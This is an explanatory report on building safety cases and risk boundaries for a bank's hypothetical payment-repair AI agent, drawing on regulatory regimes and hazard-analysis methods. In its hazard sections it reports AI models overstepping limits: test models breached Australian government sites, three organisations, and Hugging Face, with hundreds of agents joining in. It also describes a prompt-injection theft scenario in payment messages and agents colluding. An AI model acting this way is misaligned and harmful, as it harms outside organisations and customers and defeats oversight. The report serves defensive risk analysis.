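The regulation allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable:

- **Codes of practice.** The proposer follows a recognised standard that deals with the hazard.
- **A reference system.** The proposer compares the change with a similar system that has already proved safe in use. The functions, interfaces and operating conditions must be similar, and the older system must still be good enough to win approval today.
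- **Explicit risk estimation.** The proposer estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be, and compares the result with a criterion.

A proposer can save effort by using different routes for different hazards. If a good wiring standard covers electric shock, nobody has to calculate that risk from first principles. The proposer then needs explicit estimation only for hazards with neither a standard nor a precedent.

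For technical equipment, a 2015 amendment added numerical design targets. Some failures, such as a signal showing green when a train is standing on the track ahead, could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. For these, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is no more than one per billion operating hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous use. Where the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is one per 10 million hours, or one in about 1,140 years.

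No one can test a signal for 114,000 years, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and from designs in which two parts must fail together. This works poorly for software, which does not wear out but fails whenever conditions trigger an existing fault. The proposer must therefore also show that it controlled such faults through a development process that follows recognised standards. An AI agent's errors are more like software faults than failures of worn parts, and no comparable standard yet exists for building agents. A bank would therefore have no sound way to support a claim that its agent has a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

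### Automated vehicles

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is closer to what a bank needs because it covers machines that make their own decisions. The developer writes a safety case for the vehicle, and an independent assessor checks it against the standard. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for measurements that would show, after launch, whether a claim in the case has become false. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

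The standard sets no crash rate, which has advantages because a figure that suits a delivery robot at walking pace would be useless for a lorry on a motorway. But a developer could meet the standard with a well-argued case for a level of risk that the public would reject, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, describes how the company decides whether to deploy each new software release. The remaining risk must not be unreasonable, and Waymo judges this against a list of acceptance criteria. They include system safety, cyber security, verification and validation, collision-avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and impeded progress, which covers vehicles that get stuck or block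 the road.

The list makes it harder to overlook a problem because one measure looks good. A release could have a low predicted collision rate because it brakes at every shadow, but the measure of impeded progress would show the delays. Similarly, a payment agent that sends every doubtful payment to a clerk will make few errors, but customers' wages may be delayed over the weekend.

In the United States, no federal authority has to approve a car's driving software before launch, although some states require permits. Waymo therefore writes its own safety case, sets the criteria and has its own managers approve the release, so outsiders have to trust that its reviewers can reject a release. A bank deploying an agent will usually be in the same position.

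| Regime | Who writes the case | Who accepts it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas (UK) | Operator or owner | HSE and the Secretary of State, before operations | A reasoned case, with major accident risks controlled as the law requires, including ALARP |
| Health software (England) | Maker and deployer, separately | Usually each organisation's own clinical safety officer | Risks acceptable by criteria that the organisation has set |
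| Railways (EU) | Proposer of the change | Proposer, after an independent assessment; an authority for some changes | A code of practice, a reference system or explicit estimation for each hazard |
| Automated vehicles (US) | Developer | Developer, with an independent assessor under UL 4600 | No unreasonable risk, judged on the developer's own criteria |

### What a bank can borrow

The NHS's split between the maker's case and the deployer's case is the most useful thing to borrow. Suppose the invented bank bought its payment-repair agent from a software company. The company could show how often the agent chose the wrong account in tests and how it responded to false instructions hidden in payment messages. The bank would have to cover how its payment system worked and whether the hourly cap was reliable in its own case, because the company could not know either.

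A bank could most easily go wrong with the controls transferred to it. The software supplier might have tested the agent assuming that a separate system compares the payee's name with the account before any money leaves. If the bank's name check covers only domestic accounts, the supplier's safety case could be sound while the bank's agent sends money abroad without that check. Someone at the bank should list every assumption in the supplier's case and name the person responsible for making each one true.

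Unlike an NHS hospital, a bank has no standing right to ask for the maker's safety case, so it has to secure access to it by contract. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that in September 2026 Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare similarly recommended that contracts clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, including who delivers each risk control.

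The other obstacle is that DCB0129 assumes the maker knows what the product is for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may have tested it thoroughly without considering payment repair, so whoever turned the model into an agent should write the maker's case. If the bank did that itself, it has to write both the maker's case and the deployer's case. It should still keep them separate so that another part of the bank could reuse the maker's case and write only its own deployer's case.

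The railway routes would help the bank decide where to put its effort. A code of practice could cover how the agent logs in to other systems, since security standards for that already exist. A reference system could support the hourly cap, if the bank has used the same kind of limit on ordinary software for years. The bank's clerks would fail the railway test as a reference system for the agent's decisions. They do the same job, but they notice different things and make different mistakes, so the bank would need explicit estimation for the agent's errors.

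The safety officer's role also transfers well. The NHS requires a clinician because someone has to recognise which errors would hurt a patient. The bank's equivalent would be an experienced payments manager with the authority to refuse a launch, supported by people who understand the model. The NHS figures suggest that a policy requiring safety cases will achieve little unless something depends on compliance. The bank could withhold the agent's access to the payment system until that manager has recorded acceptance.

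### Where the comparison breaks down

HSE's limits apply to the chance of a death, so a bank cannot use them to decide how many payments its agent may send to the wrong account. Unlike an oil worker's death, a payment error can usually be put right by repaying the customer.

That weakens the case for gross disproportion, but does not remove it. If a wrong payment costs only the bank, the bank can reasonably stop adding controls when the next one costs more than it saves. When customers bear the harm, the bank is saving money by exposing other people to risk, much as an employer does, and it should be willing to spend more than the expected loss to protect them. Some of that harm is also hard to repair. A buyer whose deposit arrives two days late may lose the house, which a refund will not bring back, and the bank cannot undo a payment to a terrorist group by compensating someone.

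The bank's one clear advantage over the oil industry is its data. The agent releases about 120,000 payments a year on its own, so the bank can measure common errors within weeks, while an oil platform's designers have to estimate the risk of rare disasters. But the bank also faces thieves, who, unlike a gas leak, look for weaknesses. A thief who finds a message that fools the agent will send it again, so a year of good results may be a poor guide to the following week.

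The most awkward difference is probably how quickly AI agents change. An oil platform can stand for decades, and its operator must review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years. HSE's *Safety cases* lists the regulator's guidance on which changes are "material" and so require a revision. A bank's supplier may replace the model behind an agent several times in those five years. Waymo's practice of approving each release suits agents better, though fully reviewing every small edit to an agent's instructions would be a lot of work.

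The health commission recommended a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker gets certain kinds of change authorised in advance. According to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), all 44 of the commission's recommendations have since been accepted. The invented bank could adopt this approach without waiting for a regulator. It might agree in advance that developers may correct the wording of the agent's messages to customers after a standard set of tests, but a new model or tool always needs a fresh decision.

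## Define what the agent may do and where

The invented bank needs to write down what it approved before it can tell which changes to its payment-repair agent need a fresh decision. "The agent never releases more than £5,000 without a person's approval" is a more useful claim than "The agent is safe", because one unapproved payment of £5,001 would disprove it, while people could disagree about what would disprove the broader claim.

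US bank examiners now have a reason to look for claims of this kind. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework covers the technologies that SR 26-2 left out in April, but it creates no new requirements. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a bank may document, "in terms that can be tested", what a system is and is not for, what data it may reach and when a person must step in.

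The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the hypothetical agent released a £5,200 payment on its own and the money reached the right person, the same failure might still let it release a £52,000 payment.

### Why the claim covers a deployment

Hsu and colleagues propose writing such claims in an Agent Reliability Profile, a short signed document about one deployment. They use "deployment" to mean a particular model with its surrounding software, tools, credentials (logins and permissions) and environment, which one firm runs for one purpose. Each Profile names an accountable owner.

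A test of the model alone cannot support a claim about the deployment. A model with a read-only login cannot move money however badly it behaves, but the same model can if it has a login to the payment system. A supplier's test results are still useful evidence, but they describe the supplier's set-up. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) makes the same case to the Financial Stability Board, but it is not independent support because Hsu co-chairs the working group behind the letter.

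Tests of a finished product can also miss a firm's own limits. An earlier MLCommons benchmark, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, tests whether an agent stays within its supported tasks. A payment-repair product that supports payments of any size could pass that test and still break the invented bank's £5,000 limit.

The Profile should record the exact model version because suppliers can change a model, or its hidden instructions, without telling customers. The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from the fintech foundation FINOS lists this as a risk. The bank should fix the version where the supplier allows it, although the agent's answers will still vary from one run to the next.

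The owner matters because responsibility can otherwise be split between teams. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes credit systems in which the product team owned the model, engineers owned the infrastructure and compliance staff owned the policy. When someone challenged a decision, each team could say another was responsible.

### The four axes

Hsu and colleagues describe the boundary of a deployment D along four axes:

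S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the setting of use, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the set of controls. The formula has five terms because the action axis needs two lists.

**Autonomy** runs from T0 to T4. T0 and T1 leave the agent less to decide than T2, where a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent acts while a person supervises, ready to take over if the agent cannot continue. At T4 nobody has to take over, so the system must reach a safe state, a tested condition in which it can do no further harm. If the firm has not specified the limits or the fallback, the deployment gets the status U, and the firm must fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

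A higher tier is not always more dangerous. People who watch a competent machine for long periods tend to become inattentive and slow to react, so a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention.

The agent's **setting of use**, called the "operational design domain" in automated driving, covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance, including wire repair, which is close to the invented agent's job. They also expect an agent to recognise when it has left its setting and then stop, refuse or ask. This is harder than following an escalation rule. A rule can send every payment above £5,000 to a person, but the agent might also meet a held payment from the account of a customer who has just died, which no rule covers.

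**Actions** fall into twelve classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to undo. The last column shows what the invented bank allows.

| Class | Example | How hard to undo | Payment-repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile two records | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| A3 Draft | Write a memo for a person | Fully reversible | Allowed |
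| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest a decision | Fully reversible | Allowed, including proposals for larger payments |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible | Held payment records only |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly reversible | Never |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Standard notices only |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly reversible | Never |
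| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | Irreversible | Up to £5,000 a payment |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Never |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds further risk | Never |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies what the agent can do | Never |

The order is only approximate, since a bank can lift a block on a card more easily than it can take back a message. It still corrects the common mistake of judging an agent by how clever or independent it is. On this axis alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC takes a similar view, comparing a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps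 with internal drafting.

The classes don't cover the risk of data leaks. An agent that can only read could still expose thousands of customers' records, even though A1 would indicate nothing to undo. A Profile partly makes up for this with six extra entries, including data sensitivity and the number of people the agent could affect. A bank would still need a separate security assessment.

**Controls** can act on up to six layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs it, the surrounding computer environment, messages between agents, and the platform that manages them. The invented bank's hourly cap belongs to the tool layer, and human approval of larger payments belongs to the software that runs the agent. Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 controls but leave the choice to firms and their regulators, so an accurate Profile could describe a badly protected agent.

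### Checking every step

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) offers a more formal version of the boundary, which it calls an operational envelope. A run of the agent complies only if all of these hold at every step i:

- the action aᵢ is in the permitted set Π;
- the subject matter of the current state, domain(sᵢ), lies within the permitted domains Σ;
- every condition in Φ, the list of things that must always be true, holds;
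- every regulatory rule in Γ holds.

For the invented agent, the rule "releases this hour total no more than £100,000" would belong in Φ. If the agent breaks one rule during a 20-step payment repair, the run fails even if the money arrives safely. The definition lets a program check compliance by reading the log and testing each step. It also makes the legal rules explicit, and the Profile records the jurisdiction as part of the setting.

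Both methods can miss dangerous combinations of permitted actions. The payment-repair agent may correct an account number (A5) and release a payment (A9). Together, these permissions let it choose where a customer's money goes, which neither class describes. Hsu and colleagues raise this problem for groups of agents, where one fetches data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, but it also applies to one agent with several tools.

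### An example from financial crime

One of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples is a T2 agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering in retail accounts. It may read and analyse case data, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but an analyst approves every outcome. It has read-only access to customer data, and the system records the agent's evidence.

The agent may not close a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. One of its pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, is that it invents no facts in a narrative. The claim covers only structuring, in which people break up transactions to avoid attention, and the rapid movement of money. It excludes terrorist financing and sanctions evasion, so a manager could not use the Profile to justify giving the agent sanctions cases.

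### The payment-repair agent's boundary

Hsu and colleagues also sketch an agent for payment exceptions. It works at T2 and may not move funds or communicate with anyone outside the bank. The invented bank's agent may release payments and send customers standard notices, so its other limits have to be tighter.

The hypothetical agent works at two tiers. For payments up to £5,000 it is at T4, because the money is gone before a supervisor could react. Its safe state is to leave the payment on hold. For larger payments it is at T2, provided the approvals are real. The formula allows only one tier, so the bank writes the claim in two parts and gives the agent a separate login for each. The login for larger payments can submit a proposal but cannot release money.

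The bank's bounded claim might read:

> This deployment reliably repairs sterling payments between UK accounts that the bank has held because a detail is missing or does not match. At T4, it corrects and releases payments of up to £5,000 to accounts that the same customer has paid before. At T2, it proposes larger payments, which go out only after a person approves them. The payment system enforces the £5,000 limit and a cap of £100,000 an hour, checks the payee's name and logs every action. Staff can switch the agent off at any time.

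The prohibitions are just as much a part of the claim. The agent must never:

- release a payment that fraud or sanctions screening has stopped;
- release a payment to an account the customer has not paid before, or whose details changed in the past 30 days;
- split a payment to stay under the limit;
- edit saved payee details, or its own limits and permissions;
- create another agent or share its credentials.

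The ban on new accounts is needed because the agent can both correct and release payments. With the ban, a thief who fools the agent with a false instruction still cannot direct money to an account the customer has never paid. The ban on splitting stops the agent from turning a £20,000 payment into four of £5,000, each within the limit and so not seen by a person.

These prohibitions mean little if the agent's login allows more than the document does. If a bank gives the agent a clerk's login to an old payment system, for example, the agent can do whatever the clerk can, including things nobody remembered to list. Hsu and colleagues accept that firms with old systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can use, and recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner cannot produce the list.

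The agent can also make mistakes inside its boundary. If a customer has paid two people called J. Smith, the agent might send one of them £800 meant for the other without breaking any prohibition. The boundary limits where errors can happen and how large each can be, but "reliably" will stay vague until the bank also decides how many errors it will accept.

### Three levels of evidence

A Profile has the same form whatever evidence supports it, so readers need to know how strong the evidence is. Hsu and colleagues define three levels:

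- **Level 1, Asserted.** The firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, Validated.** The firm tests the agent in its own environment and finds no critical control failure under the conditions it tested.
- **Level 3, Verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

Even a Level 1 Profile can expose problems, such as a conflict between a bank's policy that gives an agent read-only access and the agent's login, which can also change records. At Level 2, the bank would find out what the login actually allows.

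Each axis has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. Suppose an outside assessor has verified the invented agent's controls (Level 3), the bank has tested the agent's setting and actions (Level 2), and the only evidence for its autonomy tier is a settings page (Level 1). The headline level is 1. The average would be 2, which would hide that nobody had tested whether the agent asks for approval or stops safely. The Profile still lists all four levels, so readers can see the work done on the controls.

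The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so a Level 1 agent that only reads public documents may well be safer than a Level 3 agent that moves money. Hsu and colleagues recommend Level 3 for higher-risk agents, which would include the invented agent. A separate mark shows that an independent assessor has run an agent on shared hidden tests, which allows comparison between firms. The mark does not raise the agent's level, because the shared test environment may differ from the bank's own.

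### Platforms on which staff build agents

At BNY, 20,000 employees were building agents on one internal platform. If each had built one agent and each agent took a day to assess, one person would need about 90 years to assess them all.

Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, in which the firm assesses the limits that the platform enforces on every agent, including the highest autonomy tier it can grant. Agents may choose tools while they run, but only from a fixed register, and the platform records the tools and permissions each session received. An independent assessor can verify the platform once, after which most agents on it need only a Level 1 Profile that refers to the baseline profile. The firm can test the riskier agents further.

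This saves a lot of work, but a fault in the platform's limits would undermine the Profile of every agent on it. The platform's Profile is also not evidence that any particular agent works well. A platform might reliably stop agents from moving more than £5,000 and still host one that sends £4,000 to the wrong person, so an agent that moves money should have its own tests.

### A proposal without field results

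The Profile is still a proposal. The version dated 2 October 2026 is the first public release, and it contains no results from real deployments. A bank should look for a later version before adopting its terms. Hsu and colleagues plan five phases of work, starting with agreement on vocabulary. They will count that phase a success if two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, but nobody has yet shown that this will happen. They also have to settle who would qualify as an independent assessor, so a bank that claims Level 3 now should explain how it chose its assessor.

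Firms and suppliers have an incentive to choose a favourable tier. The Profile counters this by basing the tier on evidence, but its designers have not yet tested whether that is enough. It also leaves fairness, consumer protection and the adequacy of cyber security to other frameworks.

Other groups are promoting their own terms. In June, the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched a scheme for finance that classifies systems by autonomy, authority, reach and persistence. It overlaps heavily with the Profile, and neither has a clear lead. The bank would lose little by using the Profile's terms, because a list of permitted actions and controls would be easy to carry over to another scheme.

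### How scope creeps

The payment agents that Saxena describes began by flagging problems and waiting for a person to act. Firms then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the system was reliable, raised the limits because the business case was clear, and connected new software for new uses. Each change was reasonable, but together they produced a high-risk system that was still governed as a cautious pilot. This mechanism is plausible, but Saxena names no firms, gives no figures and promotes her institute's classification tool, so her account cannot show how common it is.

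The invented bank could get there in four steps, each with a different manager's approval:

| Change | Reason | What the agent can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payment limit to £10,000 | Six months without a serious error | Lose twice as much in one mistake |
| Raise the hourly cap to £250,000 | A backlog every Monday | Release £2.5 million in a day instead of £1 million |
| Allow payments to new accounts | Suppliers complain about delays | Pay someone the customer has never paid |
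| Let it edit saved payee details | The same payments fail every month | Redirect payments that it never handles itself |

At launch, a thief who fooled the agent could not get it to send money to their own account. After the fourth change, the agent could save that account as the payee, send it up to £250,000 within an hour, and leave the false details in place for the customer's next payment. Probably none of the four managers would have approved all of these abilities in a single request.

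The bank can catch this by comparing every proposed change with the boundary it approved at launch, since each change will look small compared with the previous version. A change can go through quickly if the new boundary fits inside the approved one, meaning it adds no permission, lifts no prohibition, weakens no control, widens no setting and raises no tier. New wording for a customer notice would pass, but all four changes in the table would fail and go back to whoever approved the agent.

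A wider boundary also needs more evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, although this rule is a design choice rather than a derived result.

Some creep happens without a change request to review. A supplier may update the model without any change to the written boundary, and the bank would then have to retest. The person who approves the larger payments may also gradually stop reading them, which would move that part of the agent from T2 to T3 with no change to its settings. The bank would find this shift only by checking the approval logs against the claim.

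## List what can go wrong

The approved boundary would not stop the payment-repair agent from paying the wrong J. Smith, so the invented bank needs a list of hazards as well as a list of prohibitions. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Here the hazard is that the agent picks the wrong payee. If the payment is a tenant's rent, the harm is that the landlord goes unpaid and the tenant is £800 short.

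Asking experienced payments staff what worries them would be the quickest way to make the list, but they know clerks' mistakes better than an agent's. Safety engineers have more structured methods, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) compares two of them.

### Starting from what could break

Engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. The analyst lists every part of a system, or every step of a process, with its purpose, and asks how each could fail, what would follow, why it might happen and how anyone would notice. Each failure then gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The product of the three is the "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues print the detection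 scale the other way round, with 10 for failures that are easy to detect, but that would push well-hidden failures down the list.)

Suppose the example bank scores the J. Smith mistake at 7 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, because the money reaches a real payee and sets off no alarm. That gives 7 × 3 × 8 = 168. A payee search that times out and leaves the payment on hold might score 3 × 6 × 1 = 18, so the bank can fix it later.

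Multiplying the scores can produce a misleading ranking. A duplicate notice to a customer (2 × 7 × 3 = 42) would rank above a payment to a sanctioned person (10 × 1 × 4 = 40). A bank that uses the scores should first review every high-severity failure, whatever its combined score.

The larger problem is that FMEA starts with a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which nothing obviously fails. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though the search found a document, the model summarised it accurately, and the technician did as instructed.

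### Starting from what the agent does

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to prevent. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands sent and the feedback returned. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally works out what could lead to that unsafe command. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

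Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the invented agent's command to release a payment, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A wage payment stays on hold over a weekend |
| Given when it should not be | The rent goes to the wrong J. Smith |
| Too early or too late | The payment leaves before fraud screening has finished, or after the deadline for a house purchase |
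| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent releases half of a company's payroll and stops, or carries on after staff have spotted an error |

An accuracy test would probably catch only the second row. The first matters just as much to the person waiting for the wages.

Thomas also points out that a controller acts on its own model of the situation, and that accidents often happen when this model is wrong. The payment-repair agent's model comes from the records and messages it has read. If the payee list is a day old, the agent may release money to a closed account while working as its designers intended.

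Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents by listing everyone affected, identifying what each of them values, and turning each value into a possible loss. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools that list events, change events and send email, each fairly harmless on its own. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues the reason. An analyst who had listed privacy among the user's values would have foreseen this, and could have required that no email include details private to someone other than its recipient.

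Doshi and colleagues tested such rules in a small mathematical model, with software that searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. This is encouraging, but they had not yet built a version that enforces the rules on a working agent. They also limit the method to agents with one narrow job, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

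### Which method suits an agent

STPA is the better starting point for the agent, because most of the damage an agent can do comes from its actions and from combinations of parts that each work properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues the same about AI in general, saying that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. FMEA suits the ordinary equipment around the agent, such as the hourly cap, the name check and the log, because each has a clear function and can plainly fail to perform it.

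Pan and colleagues would partly disagree. They keep FMEA but widen it to four levels of failure, from lowest to highest: a technical component, the agent's working loop (it skips a check, say, or retries without end), its conduct (it breaks a rule on privacy or authority), and the network of agents and people around it. An analyst who worked through all four levels would find much of what STPA finds. By the third level, though, the analyst is asking which actions would be unacceptable, which is close to doing STPA.

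STPA does not estimate how likely hazards are, so the bank can use it to find them but will need other evidence to compare them with a limit. There is also little evidence that either method works on AI. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, who thought both methods would add useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions from mid-2022, before companies were using agents of this kind.

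### A wrong action inside the agent's authority

One thing that can go wrong is that the agent sends a rent payment to the wrong J. Smith. This harms both the payer and the landlord. The money usually arrives within seconds, but nobody may notice the mistake until the landlord asks for the rent a week later, and by then the other J. Smith may have spent it.

Errors of this kind accumulate over a long task. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and the invented agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, about 1% of repairs, or 100 payments a month, will contain one.

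### An action beyond its authority

The clearest recent cases come from AI companies' own tests. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data in at least five federal and state government websites. OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing in October that the model had not accessed any personal health records. Australia's government is still investigating, so what is known about the extent of the access comes mainly from the company.

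The limit around the test failed. The model was searching for answers, and nothing confined it to systems it had permission to use. The breach harmed an organisation that had no part in the test and did not hear about it for 84 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations the company had set up wrongly.

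The invented agent has a narrow job and few tools, so it is much less likely to end up in a government's website. Its login is the more realistic worry. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no process for giving software only the permissions its task needed, so the agents ran on accounts that could do far more. Reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify, which was a control failure even if no agent ever used them.

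### Hostile instructions hidden in documents

An agent reads text from outsiders, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. The October 2026 version of the FINOS catalogue includes this risk and describes malicious text in a firm's own document store leading the system to ignore its safety rules. The Financial Stability Board adds that an attacker can influence an agent for longer by planting false material in its memory.

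Filtering reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, the model saw only the fields it needed, never the customers' raw documents, but a carefully written value in one of those fields could still reach it. If such a value led a lender in the United States to refuse credit, the lender would probably give the applicant inaccurate reasons, which breaks the law even if nobody loses money.

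The invented agent reads payment messages, and anyone who sends a payment can write one. The ban on paying new accounts stops a thief the customer has never paid, but not one who first sells the customer a £10 lamp. A few months later, an instruction hidden in a payment message might lead the agent to "correct" a £5,000 payment so that it goes to the thief. The customer would lose the money within seconds, and the thief could try the same message on other customers until the hourly cap stopped the payments at £100,000. The bank can prevent this by having the payment system reject any correction that changes the name of the payee the customer chose.

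### One error repeated across thousands of cases

An agent that misreads a rule will probably do so every time the rule comes up, whereas a clerk who misreads it gets some payments wrong and may have a colleague who corrects the mistake. According to FINOS, a flaw that might once have affected one customer could spread across thousands in real time.

In Guda and colleagues' deployment, agents kept demanding extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them, because someone had left a superseded policy among the documents the agents consulted. The scale of the problem is unknown. It closely resembles Pan and colleagues' maintenance example, and no attacker was involved. Customers were harmed first, through delay and unnecessary paperwork. Internal audit found the problem, rather than security testing.

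The hourly cap would not catch a similar error at the invented bank. At its usual £38,000 an hour, the agent could misdirect every payment, about £380,000 in a day, without reaching the cap. The cap protects against a sudden rush of payments, like the rush of orders from faulty software that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The bank needs a separate check on whether the repairs are right.

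### Failures passed between agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The same month, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The separation between the agents and the barrier between the test and the outside world had both failed. The attack lasted three days, and the victim was again an outside organisation.

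A bank is more likely to face a failure that is harder to notice. FINOS gives the example of a compromised fraud-detection agent that wrongly clears payments, which a payment agent then processes. Customers lose money as fast as the payment agent can work, and each agent's log looks normal.

Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than it seems to. Suppose the invented bank also used an agent to clear fraud alerts, and that each of the two agents missed one fraudulent payment in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the two rates can't be multiplied for such agents. In the worst case, both agents would miss the same payments, and the second check would add nothing. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that in some hierarchies, agents acted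 outside their authorisation more often when tasks passed down a longer chain, even though they completed more of the work.

Agents at different firms can also affect one another. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) warn that trading agents can learn to collude on prices or manipulate a market, which would harm other investors. The payment-repair agent does not trade, so its bank can leave these risks off the list.

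### Silent change by the supplier

Fixing the model version does not fully protect the bank from unannounced changes by the supplier. According to FINOS, the model's behaviour can still shift when the supplier changes its hardware, compresses the model to run more cheaply, or alters its service's default settings.

The change reaches every payment at once, and other banks that use the same supplier may get it on the same day. Customers are again the first to suffer. The bank finds out sooner if the errors look strange. People notice an error like the one FINOS cites from the parcel company DPD, whose chatbot swore at a customer. If the invented agent began to guess slightly more often between two similar payees, the bank might learn of it only from complaints weeks later. A supplier outage is easier to spot, because the agent stops.

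### Testing incidents and failures in firms' own use

The Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents all happened while AI companies were testing their own models. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards for these cyber evaluations. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents will cross a weak limit, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a bank's agent would do so. The number of known cases will probably grow. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and, according to Information Age, is spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

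The public record appears to contain one detailed first-hand account of failures in a regulated firm's own use of agents, by Guda and colleagues. It describes the superseded policy, the excessive permissions, and logs that nobody could match to individual customers' cases. Guda and colleagues are consultants writing about their own project, and they do not name the lender or say how many customers the failures affected. Their description of the failures is still fairly believable, because people seldom publicise their own mistakes without reason.

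One published account gives only a minimum count of such failures, because a bank that catches an agent's mistake can repay the customer and tell its supervisor in confidence, and has little reason to publish anything. Pan and colleagues discuss two better-known failures in ordinary use, a Deloitte Australia report to the government that contained invented references and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. These don't make up for the missing reports, because neither company is a bank or an insurer and neither system took an action of its own.

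Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incident reports, because they do not include the number of tasks that went well. Pan and colleagues therefore use such reports only to identify causes of failure, and a bank should do the same.

### The payment-repair agent's hazard log

The invented bank's log has one row for each of the six hazards, each with a single owner. For this log, we assume that the bank uses a second agent to clear fraud alerts. Several of the controls were missing from the boundary the bank first wrote.

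| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
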